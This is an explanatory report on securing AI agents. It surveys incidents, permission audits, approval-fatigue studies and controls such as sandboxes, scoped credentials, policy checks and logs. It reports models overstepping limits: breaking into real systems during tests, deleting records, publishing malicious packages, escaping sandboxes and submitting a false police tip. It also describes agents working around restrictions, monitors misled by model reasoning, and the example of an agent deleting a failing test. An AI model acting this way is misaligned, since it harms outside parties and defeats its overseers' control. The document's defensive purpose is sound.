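A reviewer needs to know which settings a program uses, but rarely needs the live passwords. The company could have blocked the assistant from reading files containing secrets, or kept production passwords off that machine. Udinmwen observes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A file permission would have applied in all ten sessions, whether or not the assistant remembered being warned.

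The assistant admitted to the leak, but its explanation is weak evidence of the cause. When Anthropic questioned its own models about their behaviour in other incidents, the wording of the questions influenced the answers. The article is also tagged with AI Scout, a product of the security company NordLayer, so the case may come from a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers approve an action and choose not to be asked again. It stores these approvals in a settings file that can end up containing credentials and other secrets, and some developers have published this file along with their code. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files and another 1,160 in shared settings, saved conversations and repository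 histories.

In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents could both see internal pages and post to public repositories, and removing either ability would have prevented the leak.

### Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud platform for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a sandbox. A customer can give the Code Interpreter a "role", which is a set of permissions in Amazon's cloud that comes with temporary credentials.

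*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes two command injection flaws that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found in AgentCore's software kit. The kit did not properly check the names of software packages that agents asked to install, so an attacker who could influence a name could run commands inside the sandbox. If the customer had attached a role, the attacker could also obtain the role's credentials and use all of its permissions.

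Amazon fixed the first flaw in April 2026. Garcia found a way around that fix, and Amazon released a second one in July. Even a customer who installed every update on the day it came out remained exposed for about three months after the first fix.

During that time, the potential loss depended on the role. If no role was attached, the attacker got no cloud credentials. If the role could read one folder of test data, the attacker could read that folder. An administrator's role could have given the attacker the company's whole cloud account. Both flaws score 7.3 out of 10 for severity under one version of the standard scoring system and 8.4 under a newer one, but neither score accounts for what a customer's own role allows. The industry analyst Mitch Ashley told Smith that "the sandbox held as it is designed to do", and that the impact now depends on what happens inside it.

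Researchers also found a problem on Google's AI platform that came more directly from permissions. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that a single edit permission was enough to create a malicious agent there. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. Parisel's model of connected agents is meant to reveal this kind of link.

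### Test models on the open internet

AI companies test how well their models can hack before releasing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests in which a Claude model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. The models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products because the tests were meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

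Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. In September it reported a fourth incident from January, found in transcripts that the first search had missed.

| Model | What it reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside parties | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | The model took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
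| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public registry of Python software | Fifteen outside systems ran its malicious package, and it got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model recognised that the target was real and stopped |

When Anthropic published the first three cases, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The models had used basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so better security at those organisations might have stopped some of the attacks.

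In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access and they had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had changed its view and concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing the task. The two explanations are compatible, since the misconfiguration gave the models internet access and their recklessness made them more likely to use it for attacks. The research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed parts of its run, the model usually continued the attack.

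Anthropic also tested whether a reminder would stop Mythos 5. It replayed parts of the run from just before harmful actions and added an instruction to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder.

A clear rule at the start might work better, because in these replays the model was already partway through an attack. Anthropic thought in July that such a rule would probably have kept its models off the internet. But the original runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model could stop following an instruction long before the end.

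Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which check a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in tests. Closing the network connection is simpler because it doesn't depend on interpreting what the model wrote. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

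Isolating agents also depends on software, which can have flaws. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw that had no patch, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer includes internet access in its cyber tests by default.

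### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude models exploited basic flaws to run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most cases as persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

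In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip that falsely suggested it had seen someone connected with the case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

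The tip did not get past the spam filter, so it did little immediate harm, but Anthropic did not find it until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police learned of it on October 7, though Anthropic's note gives October 8. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If a similar tip had got past the filter, detectives could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic told them it was false.

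Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it from submitting other forms. Lists of forbidden actions often have gaps like this, because whoever writes them has to think of everything that could go wrong. A browser that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip, though it would also have ruled out many of the tasks Anthropic wanted to test. Offline copies of the pages would have let the model fill in forms without sending them to anyone.

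Some of the affected websites had also exposed more access than they should have. Bot Mutiny describes a local government's property map whose settings file contained working access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 used the tokens to query the server behind the map directly. The model shouldn't have done this, but the tokens also shouldn't have been readable in that file.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also moved some public tests offline and built a tool that blocked all the described cases in Anthropic's own trials. This result is encouraging, but known cases are easier to block than new ones.

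### Why these cases give no rate

Anthropic's first search may not show how often such incidents happen. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents Anthropic reported in July. But in the British institute's tests, nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, had unsanctioned effects on outsiders.

The two figures differ so much partly because Anthropic and the institute counted different things. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, probably including many in which it never did, whereas the institute had deliberately opened the connection. Anthropic also counted break-ins, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations. In both cases the models were attempting hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so neither figure is a good guide to how often an ordinary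 office agent causes harm.

Most public information about these incidents also depends on what companies look for and choose to disclose. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's disclosure, later extended it to about 481 million transcripts, and found no other cases as severe or worse. However, it relied on its own model to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged. The evaluation organisation METR is conducting an independent investigation. According to Bot Mutiny, The Verge reported that Google's Gemini had gained access to three real companies' websites by guessing during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it.

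Companies that keep poor records may never discover their own incidents. Security vendors tend to publish cases that make their products look useful. The GitHub and AgentCore findings come from demonstrations by researchers, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it.

### Three causes and the limits that address them

These incidents resulted from hostile text, the agent's own mistakes or recklessness, or the operator's misconfiguration. In the GitHub case, the agent had no reason to open the private repositories until it read the stranger's issue. The coding assistant that leaked passwords apparently did so without being prompted by hostile text. Anthropic's hacking tests involved both misconfiguration and recklessness, and the false police tip came from both a gap in the instructions and the model's poor judgement.

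What to repair depends on what caused the incident. Training a model to ignore hostile instructions wouldn't necessarily stop it from reading a password file by mistake, and neither that training nor making the model less error-prone would close a network connection that someone had left open. But some access limits work regardless of why the agent acted.

| Limit | Hostile text | Agent's mistake or recklessness | Operator's misconfiguration |
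|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read only what its task needs | A stranger's issue can't lead it to private code | A search for a missing file doesn't uncover passwords | An open connection exposes less data |
| The agent can send data and make changes only in approved places | Private data has no route to the public | A test model can't attack outside systems | A second barrier still holds if the first one is open |
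| Credentials expire when the task ends | An attacker has less time to use a stolen token | A leaked token soon stops working | A forgotten token doesn't become standing access |

The first two limits would have prevented or reduced the harm in most of these cases. Expiry is weaker because an agent can leak data or damage a system within seconds. The approved places also have to be specific. A list of permitted websites would not have stopped the GitHub leak, since GitHub would have been on it. The limit needed to specify which repositories the agent could write to.

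Misconfiguration is the hardest cause to guard against because it can remove the limit on an agent's access. Anthropic intended its test environments to have no internet access, but its models reached the internet because nobody had checked that it was blocked. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An operator can also block all access by default, so that a forgotten setting leaves the agent with too little access instead of too much. A second barrier should work separately from the first, or one mistake could disable both.

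Access limits can't prevent harm that an agent does with access it needs. For example, an assistant that submits insurance claims must be able to send forms to the insurer, so it can also send a false one. A narrow credential would keep the assistant out of other systems, but a person or another program would still have to check what it wrote on the form.

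## What audits, surveys and approval records show about permissions

Excess access made many of these incidents possible, and several audits have tried to measure how common it is. Parkinson and colleagues cite two of the best-known results as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege: 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permission than they needed, and accounts on cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure is about AI agents, and both depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

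### GitHub workflows

A GitHub workflow is a script that runs automatically, for example to test new code when someone submits it. GitHub gives it a temporary token to access the repository. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows and classed 99.8% as overprivileged because their tokens could write to the repository as well as read it.

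The researchers checked whether each workflow's file had a "permissions" setting, not what the workflow did with its token. Only about 900 files had the setting. The rest got GitHub's default, which at the time was read and write access, so the 99.8% shows that almost nobody had changed the default. Some of these workflows must have needed write access, since the sample favoured projects whose workflows change the repository. GitHub had introduced the finer permission settings only in 2021.

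GitHub has since made read-only access the default for new repositories. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* followed 18,938 workflows in popular projects and found that the share with no permissions setting fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

A newer audit, *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), examined the jobs that make up workflows. All the steps in a job share one token, even though some steps run code written by strangers. The researchers call a job overprivileged if any step gets a permission that only another step needs. They found that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs were overprivileged, but the 12,915 include single-step jobs, which can't meet the definition, and jobs the researchers couldn't assess. Among the 6,175 multi-step jobs they could assess, the share was 97%.

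The researchers then ran 39 of the flagged jobs and recorded which permissions each step used. In 38 of them, at least one step had permissions it didn't use. Only 14 jobs still counted as overprivileged when the researchers ignored permission to read public material. Those 14 are more serious, because an outsider gains little from a token that can only read public code. In a separate group of 42 overprivileged jobs, an average of six steps per job had write access and only one needed it.

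### Cloud and office accounts

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. Microsoft counted the permissions of "identities", which include employees' accounts and accounts used by programs. More than 60% of these identities had not used any of their permissions in 90 days, so idle accounts explain much of the result.

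More than half of the identities were also "super admins" with access to everything. The cloud platforms have over 40,000 permissions between them, so a super admin who used 400 of them would have used only 1%. Few accounts need that much access, but the percentage makes it look as if nearly every permission could be removed.

Accounts used by programs are the closest comparison to agents. They used less than 5% of their permissions, and over 80% of the accounts were inactive. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put overall use of permissions at 2% across 209 million identities. Microsoft sold a product for trimming unused permissions, so it had a reason to publicise low figures.

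Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), which the data security company produced with the authorization company Oso, covers 2.4 million workers over 90 days. Its headline is hard to reconcile with its details. Only 4% of workers did anything at all in most of the applications, and those workers used 17% of their permissions. If active and idle workers had similar permissions, total use would be

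4% × 17% ≈ 0.7%,

which would leave more than 99% unused. The 96% seems to describe idle accounts rather than permissions. The 17% is more informative about people who actually use the software, but it may understate their excess access. Under the definition in Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a salesperson who can read 500 records and opens one has used 100% of that permission.

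An unused permission may still be necessary. An engineer may need the permission to restore backups only once a year, and a 90-day audit would probably count it as excess.

These audits can't show what share of its permissions an agent uses. An agent might use a larger share than a person does, because it works quickly and may try many tools, including some more powerful than it needs, but that wouldn't make it safer. Many agents work through accounts and tokens that people created for themselves, and an agent with an employee's account also gets the permissions that the employee never uses. The GitHub results suggest that most agents will keep whatever access their platform gives them by default.

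### Why users approve most requests

In principle, a user who approves each action could stop an agent from misusing broad access. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic attributes this largely to approval fatigue, meaning that people stop reading the prompts. But people would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were harmless, and you can't tell from the approval rate which explanation is right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, four of which are dangerous. A careful user might reject those four and another 26 that are harmless but unhelpful, while a careless user might reject 30 harmless requests and approve all four dangerous ones. Both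 users would have an approval rate of 97%.

Some evidence suggests that dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic ran an automated check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The check blocked 0.4%, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false alarms. Its employees may not be typical users, and the check missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Even so, users reject 3% to 7% of permission prompts, a far higher share than the check blocked.

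The best evidence that people don't check permission prompts comes from an experiment Anthropic described in August. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the coding agent and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

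The decline fits the fatigue explanation, but fatigue can't be the main problem if testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. Many may never have read the prompts or understood the commands. The late figure of 5% is also close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject. This comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones by then.

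The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it published the results when it replaced most prompts with an automated check by default.

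Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may find it easier to judge whether a plan suits their project than whether a line of code is safe.

Both explanations are probably right, and one may cause the other, since people who see hundreds of harmless prompts learn that checking rarely finds a problem. To measure each effect, a researcher would need to know which requests were dangerous and compare how often users rejected the dangerous and harmless ones. If the rates were equal, users weren't checking. In a stronger experiment, the researcher would insert simulated dangerous prompts at random times into the real work of developers who had agreed to take part, and record whether they rejected each prompt and how long they spent on it.

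Approval rates also leave out everything an agent does without asking. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with approval prompts turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users have created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow practically anything. A user who reads every prompt carefully could still miss a dangerous action because it ran without one.

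### Teleport's survey

Surveys can cover many more organisations than one vendor's records. The most widely reported result comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). Teleport, which sells access controls, commissioned a research firm to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025. The leaders were in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Organisations with "over-privileged" AI had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that gave AI only the access it needed.

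The survey's definition of AI extends well beyond agents to include "AI-powered workloads", chat tools, compliance automation and incident detection. Teleport asked whether AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same task, and 51% of respondents answered "slightly" and 19% "significantly". But in its report, Teleport describes the over-privileged group as organisations whose AI had more access than it needed. That is a different test, because a backup program, for example, may need to read every file in the company even though no employee should.

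Teleport doesn't publish the questionnaire, the sizes of the two groups or a definition of an incident. If the over-privileged group is the 70% who answered "slightly" or "significantly", the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| AI systems' access | Organisations | Incident rate | Organisations with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than needed | 144 | 76% | 109 |
| Appropriate to the task | 61 | 17% | 10 |
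| Total | 205 | 58% | 119 |

The total is close to the 59% of respondents who reported a confirmed incident (35%) or a suspected one (24%), so the 76% and 17% almost certainly include unconfirmed incidents. The 17% rate is based on only about ten organisations with an incident, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Teleport treats the gap as cause and effect. A press release from Teleport (2026) has a headline claiming that over-privileged systems "drive" higher incident rates, and Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, claims that least privilege "decreases" them. There are other plausible explanations:

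- Organisations that use AI more may both give it more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong.
- People who have had an incident may decide afterwards that the AI had too much access.
- People who already worry about access may be quicker to suspect AI when something breaks.

Teleport uses the first explanation elsewhere in its report. Financial services companies had an incident rate of 84%, which Teleport suggests is probably because they are further along in adopting AI rather than less secure. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had a rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the others. Heavy use of AI could explain all three differences, but Teleport doesn't report a comparison of organisations with similar levels of use.

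Excess access very probably causes some incidents, as the leak from private GitHub repositories showed. But the survey can't show that narrowing access would cut incidents by a factor of 4.5. To test that, researchers would need to measure permissions before any incident and then follow organisations with similar numbers of agents. Better still, a company could narrow the access of a randomly chosen half of its agents and compare the results.

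### What organisations report and what they can see

A second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), collected 445 online responses from IT and security professionals in late 2025. Agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

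Only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their permissions, while 53% reported violations. Zenity's chief executive concluded that violations are routine at nine in ten organisations, but this counts everyone outside the 8% as having routine violations, including those who did not report any.

Fewer organisations have formal policies for agents than use agents. In the same survey, 31% of organisations had formally adopted such a policy, and only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. In Teleport's survey, 43% said AI changed their infrastructure at least monthly without human review, and 7% didn't know how often this happened. Okta, which sells login systems, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what the agents could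 access.

These survey answers are hard to check against logs. The cloud and office audits used real activity records, but mostly for people and ordinary programs. Anthropic's approval records cover an agent, but only one product. None of these studies compared an organisation's answers about its agents with its logs.

Many organisations couldn't make that comparison. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human*, based on 228 responses in January 2026, reports this problem. Aembit, which paid for the survey, sells access management for agents, but the technical reason is sound. If an agent uses an employee's token, the log may record only the employee's name. Respondents may therefore have blamed agents for some human mistakes, or the reverse. Organisations would have to give each agent its own identity before their logs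 could show whether an agent or a person had acted.

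## Engineering practices for limiting damage

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build (the automated process that compiles and tests a project's code). The agent has to read the build log, download libraries, edit the code, run the tests and propose the change. These steps are all legitimate, but the log may contain text from strangers, the libraries are other people's programs, and a bad change could reach customers. A well-defended system uses several controls because no single one catches every problem.

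### Why the checks go outside the model

The developer could just tell the model to leave everything else alone, and training could make it more likely to obey. Surapani and colleagues consider such training useful because it reduces the number of bad requests that other controls have to catch. But it can't guarantee a refusal, and attackers can try again. If a hostile instruction worked 2% of the time and each attempt was independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

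1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Written rules have the same weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the security instructions in the text files of OpenClaw and similar agents only guide the model, so later text can override them. Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 had also lost more than half its effect after three turns.

Another reason is that developers train agents towards measurable goals that only approximate what people want. An agent that has learned to make tests pass might delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. Such an agent would be a poor judge of whether its own actions were acceptable.

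Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's model to a user of an operating system. The operating system doesn't rely on users to stay out of each other's files. Its core, the kernel, checks each request. In an agent, the program that runs the model should check the model's requests in the same way. The researchers found that four widely used agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) all enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the code that handles input may therefore be able to bypass the check. It would be safer to run the check in a separate program that the agent can't modify.

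### An identity for the agent

The build agent first needs its own identity, so that GitHub and the company's logs record its actions separately from the developer's. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should also keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not listed. Surapani and colleagues suggest recording who operates the agent, who authorised it, which tools it can use and when its authority ends.

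The agent has to prove its identity before it has any credentials. The platform that runs it can confirm that identity, but this initial identity shouldn't include permission to read or change the code, or it would give broad access on its own.

If the agent and the developer have separate identities, the company can suspend the agent without locking out the developer. But an identity doesn't stop a registered agent from misusing the access it has. The main drawback is the work of keeping the registry accurate, especially when agents start helpers that exist for only a few minutes. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome registration encourages unregistered "shadow agents".

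### A short-lived credential

A separate service then issues a credential for this task, after checking who asked for the work and what the company's policy allows. The service has to be separate because an agent that issues its own credentials could give itself more access. For the failing build, the credential might let the agent read and write one repository and read its build logs for an hour. The repository's settings should block direct changes to the main branch, since write permission may apply to every branch.

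If a malicious library steals this credential, the attacker can't open the company's other repositories and has at most an hour to use it, though an hour may be enough to do damage. Permissions are also less specific than tasks. Surapani and colleagues note that permission to send email normally doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. Similarly, permission to write code allows an agent to either repair or sabotage it.

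An access token's expiry time rarely matches the task exactly. A one-hour token lasts too long for a ten-minute repair but could expire halfway through a longer job, causing it to fail. The Model Context Protocol authorization rules let clients ask for a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without another login. This keeps long jobs running, but a client with a one-hour token may then have access for much longer. The issuing service also has to be reliable, because if it fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

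### The policy check

Before each tool call, a policy check compares the tool and its inputs with the task. The check would let the build agent edit source files, run tests and open a pull request in this repository. If text in the build log led the agent to try to email someone, the check would block the call because the task doesn't involve email.

An agent's permissions have to be checked every time it uses them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial approval. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check.

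Surapani and colleagues compare six places for the check:

| Where the check runs | What it can judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool's name and inputs | Calls that reach the tool by another route |
| In the program that runs the agent | The sequence of steps | Agents built with other frameworks |
| In a wrapper around the tool | Inputs, such as a file path or recipient | Hidden side effects of the tool |
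| At the tool server or a gateway | The credential and its target | The user's task and the influence of untrusted text |
| In the sandbox or operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Whether a permitted action fits the task |
| At the service that receives the request | The final operation | Often everything about the requester except the credential |

In the example of the meeting invitation that asks for salary details, a gateway at the email service could check only that the credential was valid and the recipient was outside the organization. It would have to block all outside email or let the email with the salary details through. A check in the program that runs the agent could take the invitation into account, but it couldn't stop a call that bypassed that program. Using both covers more cases, but someone has to keep the two sets of rules consistent.

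Checking tool calls one at a time misses dangerous combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it. Some research systems label data by source and block risky combinations, but they need to keep the labels accurate while the model summarises and rewrites the data.

Even a good policy check can miss a bad repair. For example, an agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the code, and the check could allow it because the agent has permission to change that file. Rules strict enough to prevent this would also block legitimate repairs, because sometimes the test itself is wrong. Somebody also has to write the rules, investigate refusals and update the rules as the tools change.

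### The sandbox

A coding agent should work in a sandbox that contains a copy of the repository and its build tools, but not the developer's other files. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI do this for their coding agents. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because a compromised agent can use unrestricted access to either one to get around limits on the other. OpenAI's Codex agents have no network access by default and can edit files only in the active workspace.

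A build usually has to download libraries, so the sandbox needs some network access. The safest arrangement is to allow connections only to an internal store of approved packages. If a library turns out to be malicious, it can damage the temporary copy of the project, but it can't read the developer's passwords or send the code to an arbitrary address.

A sandbox doesn't protect anything the owner puts inside it, such as the cloud credentials in the AgentCore case. It also can't screen what the agent sends through an approved connection, such as a pull request that contains a secret. The sandbox is also software that needs patches, as OpenAI found when its models escaped an isolated test environment.

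Realistic tests often need a database or another service, so most of the effort in setting up a sandbox goes into building safe copies of them. If that takes too long, developers may connect the sandbox to the real database, and the sandbox then no longer protects that data.

### Approval for irreversible actions

After an agent opens a pull request is a good time for a person to review its work, because nothing has reached customers yet. If merging the change automatically releases a new version, the agent shouldn't be able to merge it without approval.

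Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" recreates the confused deputy problem with a human as the deputy, because they can't see what authority they are lending. They recommend showing the operation, its target and inputs, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. For the build, the prompt could show that the change affects three files, removes one test and will trigger a release, and that the agent read an issue filed by a stranger while preparing it. The reviewer should be able to edit or narrow the request as well as approve or reject it.

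The approval prompt should be generated from the actual change, not from the agent's summary. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which an agent gives reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wears them down with requests. The system's designers or operators should also decide which actions need approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. If the agent decided, hostile text could lead it to skip approval.

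Approval can catch the deleted test, which the other controls would allow. But it depends on the reviewer's attention, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed the dangerous command. It also makes the agent wait, which may be a problem for overnight work. Fewer and better approval prompts should help with both. Bengio and colleagues also describe a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that an operator can undo them together. Approving an action beforehand is less necessary when it is easy to undo.

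### The log

The system should record each tool call, including its inputs and result, the identity and authority used to make it, and the policy decision. It should also record refused calls, since several refused attempts to read other repositories may be the first sign of an attack.

The agent shouldn't be able to write to this log, or an attacker who controlled the agent could erase the evidence. Some systems also add a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute the fingerprints after changing an entry, so it helps to store some of them elsewhere.

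A log helps people find a harmful action, understand it and stop the next one, if somebody reads the log or sets up useful alerts. It doesn't prevent the first harmful action, and it can't show what the developer meant. A digital signature can show that the developer's key authorised a repair, but not that the developer intended every edit the agent made.

Detailed logs take up a lot of storage and can contain passwords, private code and personal data, which makes the logs themselves a target for attackers. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records of high-risk actions and summaries of the rest. However, an investigator may later need the full record of an action that seemed low-risk at the time.

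### Withdrawing access

When the developer accepts or abandons the repair, the system should cancel the agent's access token and any refresh token, stop its helpers and delete the sandbox. It should keep the log and a record that the agent existed. Surapani and colleagues separate suspending or retiring an agent from deleting its record, so investigators can still trace its actions.

Withdrawing an agent's permission has to work even in the middle of a task. In one proposed test, a user gives an agent an hour to query a database but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. The system should refuse a new query at minute 50, and it also has to handle any query that was already running. Stopping a half-finished code edit does little harm because nobody has merged it, but stopping a payment between two systems partway through could leave their records inconsistent.

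The operator needs a way to stop the agent that the agent can't disable. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM design that first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and finally shuts it down. Even a complete shutdown doesn't recover data that has left the system, or cancel other people's keys that the agent has read.

### Seven requirements for authorization

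Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements that an authorization system for agents should meet, along with what remains unsolved in each:

| Requirement | What it means | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The system can trace every call through a verified chain of people and agents | Rebuilding the chain across organisations |
| Explicit delegation | A machine-readable grant states the permitted operations, resources, recipients, time and purpose | Translating ordinary requests into such grants |
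| Narrowing at each step | No agent passes on more authority than it received | Proving this to another organisation's software |
| Limits on aggregation | The combined use of information stays within the task | No existing mechanism does this |
| Validity over time | Authority ends or changes with the task, and people can withdraw it | Stopping helpers and pending calls |
| Enforcement at each call | An independent control can refuse or change any call | There is no standard way to guarantee this |
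| Tamper-resistant records | Investigators can link actions to people and trust the logs | Combining logs across organisations without exposing private data |

Limiting aggregation is the hardest because each action may be harmless on its own. Suppose a company lets an agent ask for average salaries but not for anyone's individual salary. If the average for ten employees is £50,000 and the average for nine of them is £48,000, the tenth earns

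10 × £50,000 − 9 × £48,000 = £68,000.

Database researchers have studied such problems for decades, but an agent can also combine emails, calendars, code and its own general knowledge. The build agent might be allowed to read the code, a list of which customers use each version and the release schedule. Together, these could reveal which customers' software has a serious flaw and how long it will remain unfixed.

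Labels can record which sources contributed to an answer, but not everything a reader could infer from it. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms and found only partial help from two of them, information-flow controls and records of where data came from. The best available protection is to keep the agent away from sources it doesn't need and to review what it sends out.

For one organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools, Surapani and colleagues consider attributability and enforcement at each call essential, and good records important for compliance. The other four requirements become more urgent as agents delegate work or cross organisational boundaries.

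They also rated three possible set-ups. Amazon's Bedrock Agents did better than an ordinary MCP system with OAuth at tracing calls and keeping records, but neither narrowed authority between agents. A hypothetical workflow between two organisations with no shared login system, policy vocabulary or log store met none of the seven requirements. These ratings are judgements based on documentation, so a real installation could be better or worse.

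### A routine for patching

The controls around the build agent are software and need security patches, as do its libraries, plugins and tool servers. The patching routine starts with an inventory of everything the agent uses, including each item's version, where it runs, who can reach it and which credentials it holds.

Plugins are easy to overlook, but a software list that includes only the main program would miss much of the risk. OpenClaw users can add "skills", which are instructions that may come with programs, and marketplaces offer more than a million of them, according to Pirch and colleagues. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. OpenClaw itself had more than 100 CVEs within about six months of its November 2025 release.

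The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, when buying agent systems. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry of agents with the agents that are running. The same comparison can find unregistered tool servers, which a developer can start on a laptop in a few minutes without telling anyone.

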